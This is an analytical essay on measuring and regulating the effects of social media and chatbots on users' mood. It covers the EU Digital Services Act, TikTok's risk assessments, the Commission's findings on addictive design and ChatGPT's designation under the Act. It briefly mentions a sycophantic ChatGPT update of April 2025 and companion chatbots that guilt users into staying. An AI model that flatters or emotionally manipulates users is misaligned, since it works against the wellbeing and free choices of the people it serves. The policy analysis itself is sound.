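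Asking for consent first would leave only volunteers in the experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got people's consent before including them in the offer to leave Facebook, but users hadn't agreed to be placed in a group with or without adverts, and no ethics board reviewed the study. A reasonable compromise would be to tell all users that the company runs such tests, let them opt out, and ask permission before any questions about mood. Researchers could still analyse people who switched versions as members of their original group, as Huszár and colleagues did with users who turned ranking off. An outside board should be able to end a test early, because a company that has found a serious harm can't justify exposing people to it for the rest of the year to measure it more precisely.

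Taking a system away can also hurt people. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, perhaps 100,000 people. Taking a chatbot from a random half of them purely for research would be hard to justify. But once a company has decided to retire a model, it could give some randomly chosen users an extra month and compare their moods with those of users who had already lost it. Nobody would lose the model earlier than planned, and the company would learn how much the loss hurts and how quickly people recover.

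## The European Union's duty to assess risks to mental wellbeing

A company that could survey millions of its users about their mood may see no reason to. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess whether they seriously harm people's mental wellbeing, but it lets them choose the method.

### What the Act requires

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises their duties, of which four matter most for mood:

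| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess "systemic risks" every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers |

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

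The risks in Article 34 include negative effects on public health and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". The Act doesn't define "serious". Pałka and Ilczuk (2026), in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*, distinguish the mental wellbeing of individuals from mental health as part of public health. This distinction matters for small effects. A drop of 0.06 SD, equal in size to the benefit from leaving Facebook, isn't serious for a typical user. But on a platform with 45 million users, under the assumptions in the earlier examples, it would push about 500,000 more people into distress. A company that looked only for serious harm to individuals could leave out this effect, so the public-health wording is the better basis for assessing effects on a population's mood.

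### TikTok's risk assessment

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok accepted that seeing many similar videos could harm people's wellbeing even if each video complied with its rules. It put this risk in the same category as long sessions and social comparison, and rated the category as a whole. It rated severity "Medium-High", probability "Likely", and the risk remaining after its safeguards "Medium".

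These ratings have no unit. "Medium" could mean that everyone feels 0.01 SD worse or that 2% of users feel 0.5 SD worse. A single rating also can't separate the effect of the recommender system from the effect of users comparing themselves with others.

TikTok supported the "Medium" rating partly with figures on its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition, called dispersion, spaces out videos that don't break the rules. As Isola points out, removal figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people had adopted the tools it offers users, but not whether the tools helped. None of this evidence measures how anyone felt or compares users who had a safeguard with users who didn't.

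TikTok has made such a comparison possible before. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok had withheld these changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded an explanation in August 2026.

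The control group could show whether the changes worked, which a single death can't. On a platform with 100 million users, the group would contain 10 million people, enough to detect an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations even if the response rate were as low as in the Facebook survey. The case also shows why such a group needs outside supervision, since withholding a safeguard from vulnerable teenagers is hard to justify unless there is real doubt that it works.

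Companies published a new round of assessments in late 2026. Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its assessment, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Scott and Jahangir caution that the assessments and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

### What an auditor could check

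Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Age verification is easy to check, because a site either has it or doesn't. An auditor checking a "Medium" rating for risk to wellbeing would have nothing definite to compare it with. If the company had run an experiment, the auditor could check whether it assigned users at random, whether the groups were similar beforehand and whether the results included people who had stopped using the service. The Commission's rules for these audits also let auditors run their own tests, including on algorithms. They could use test accounts to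 see how quickly a feed fills with videos about sadness, although this would measure exposure, not mood.

### How researchers request data

Before the Act, researchers depended on whatever companies chose to share, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator, explains. In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules, for requests for data that isn't public. A request goes through five steps:

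1. Researchers apply through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision.
2. They show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. They also disclose their funding, explain why they need the data to study a systemic risk or a company's response to it, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
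3. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the company a request that specifies the data and how the researchers will use it, for example on a secure computer system.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
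5. The company provides the data.

Coordinators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, mainly on illegal content, advertising and AI features, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They were still assessing the applications, and the Commission did not say how many had been approved. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that by September, AlgorithmWatch was using this kind of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries were drawing readers away from news sites.

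A researcher studying mood could request the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product. The delegated act lists these results as an example of data researchers can request. But if the company never asked users how they felt, it has no mood results to share, and researchers can't use Article 40 to make it run a new test.

Researchers could instead ask volunteers about their mood and request a record of what the feed showed each of them. The record would include posts people scrolled past, which donated data often lacks. The study would still be observational, with the same confounding that gave the Instagram estimate the wrong sign.

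### Enforcement against addictive design

In 2026 the Commission issued three preliminary findings about designs that might harm users' wellbeing. It described them in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

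| Date | Service | Design | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | TikTok ignored how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | The same features | Meta disregarded information on minors' use at night, and users could easily dismiss its time limits |
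| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendations of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image | TikTok didn't assess the risk properly or reduce it enough |

For the February and July findings, the Commission relied on the companies' risk assessments, internal data and documents, published research, and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. It mentioned no experiment of its own. Night-time use is a reasonable warning sign, but it measures behaviour and doesn't show whether a teenager sleeps badly because of TikTok or opens TikTok because she can't sleep.

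Martin reports that officials in the November investigation analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so that the case would be about repetition. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

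This is good evidence about what the feed showed, if the tests resembled ordinary use, but weaker evidence about mood, because experts judged how the videos would affect people and apparently nobody asked the viewers. Officials kept the test methods secret so that companies couldn't game them. TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence, but outside researchers can't check whether the tests produced feeds like those real people get.

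The Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok lowered anyone's mood, because a company can break the law just by assessing a risk poorly or doing too little about it. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could protect itself by never measuring mood. But it also means the Commission could win a redesign that makes nobody feel better. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and TikTok to rely on what users say they want to see instead of how long they watch. A very limited test of a similar idea on Twitter reduced anger and sadness in the feed. TikTok could introduce the change for a random group of users first, then ask both that group and the remaining users how they feel.

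TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

Julian Morgan considers addictive design a serious harm, but objects in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that Articles 34 and 35 don't mention autoplay or infinite scroll, so a company could hardly have known that it had to turn them off. The Commission has the power to publish guidelines on specific risks, but hasn't done so for addictive design. Morgan's objection is strong against demands for particular redesigns but weaker against the criticism that companies ignored data on night-time use, since a duty to assess risks must at least include looking at relevant information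 they already have.

A final decision may take a long time. The decision against X came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, TikTok would get a decision on addictive design in mid-2027 and one on its recommendations in spring 2028, and could then challenge them in court.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The label is odd, but the Act has no category for very large AI services, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services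 Act*.

ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but people who confide in ChatGPT often don't need to search the web. If OpenAI assessed only search, it could leave out most affective use. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unsettled whether the designation extends to the chat function, though they see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If chat is included, OpenAI may have to assess the risks of some model updates before release, and an update like the sycophantic one of April 2025 would be an obvious candidate.

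The size threshold leaves another gap, because a companion app with 5 million users in the EU would be exempt from these duties however strongly it affected those users.

### Laws elsewhere

Other laws on chatbots mostly aim to prevent particular harms:

| Law | What it targets | Must companies measure emotional effects? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | No |
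| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots that expose users to suicide or self-harm content, among other risks | Partly: they must measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and, from July 2027, report how often they refer users to crisis services |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI services (December 2025) | Extreme emotions and dependence, among other risks | Yes, for individual users, so that the company can intervene |

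A companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty for leaving might break the AI Act's ban if it caused significant harm, but one that merely made them sadder would not. California's count of referrals, like OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis, can change even when users' distress doesn't. The Chinese draft came closest to requiring companies to measure mood. But without a comparison group, a company that monitors its users' emotions can't tell whether its chatbot caused them, and the monitoring is intrusive.

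In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measured and monitored the harmful effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Such demands can reveal existing measurements, but they don't require a company to make new ones.

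### Should measurement be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory experiments is that only the company can assign millions of ordinary users to different versions of its product. Outsiders depend on volunteers, and their trials are usually too small to detect effects of 0.01 or 0.02 standard deviations. Governments also need to know whether the changes they impose work. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether the protections for teenagers in Meta's US settlement work.

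Privacy is a more serious objection to sharing data than to running experiments. A person's chats, viewing history and answers about depression would be very sensitive if researchers held them all. But to estimate an average effect on mood, a regulator needs only the average, the spread and the number of answers in each group. An auditor could check the calculation inside the company. Studying small vulnerable groups would require more care, because it is easier to trace answers to individuals when there are only a few.

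The same approach largely answers the concern about trade secrets, since a regulator can learn that one ranking makes people unhappier than another without knowing how either works. One official told reporters that the TikTok investigation hadn't needed the exact algorithm. Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size, which already run product tests and user surveys. It is a stronger objection for a small companion app, which may not have enough users to detect a small effect.

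The hardest objection is that companies may stop studying harms if regulators punish them for what they find. Suppose a study is worth B to a company and has a probability p of finding harm, which would then cost the company F in fines and lawsuits. Suppose also that a company that does no study has a probability q of paying a penalty G. The company gains by doing the study if

B + q·G > p·F

The Commission raises F, and makes voluntary research less attractive, when it uses internal documents as evidence. Acting against a company for failing to assess a risk raises q·G, which makes that research more attractive, and making experiments compulsory would raise q·G further. A regulator could also lower F by promising not to penalise a company for harm, provided that the company measured it, reported it promptly and fixed it.

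Even a compulsory experiment could be useless if the company designed it to find nothing. With 1,000 people in each group, it would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.09 SD, which is one and a half times the effect of leaving Facebook. The company could then truthfully report that it had found no significant harm. The rules would have to specify the mood questions, the length of the experiment and the smallest effect it must be able to detect. They should also require the company to publish the range of effects consistent with the data, so that a regulator can tell whether the product is harmless or the test was too weak to detect harm.
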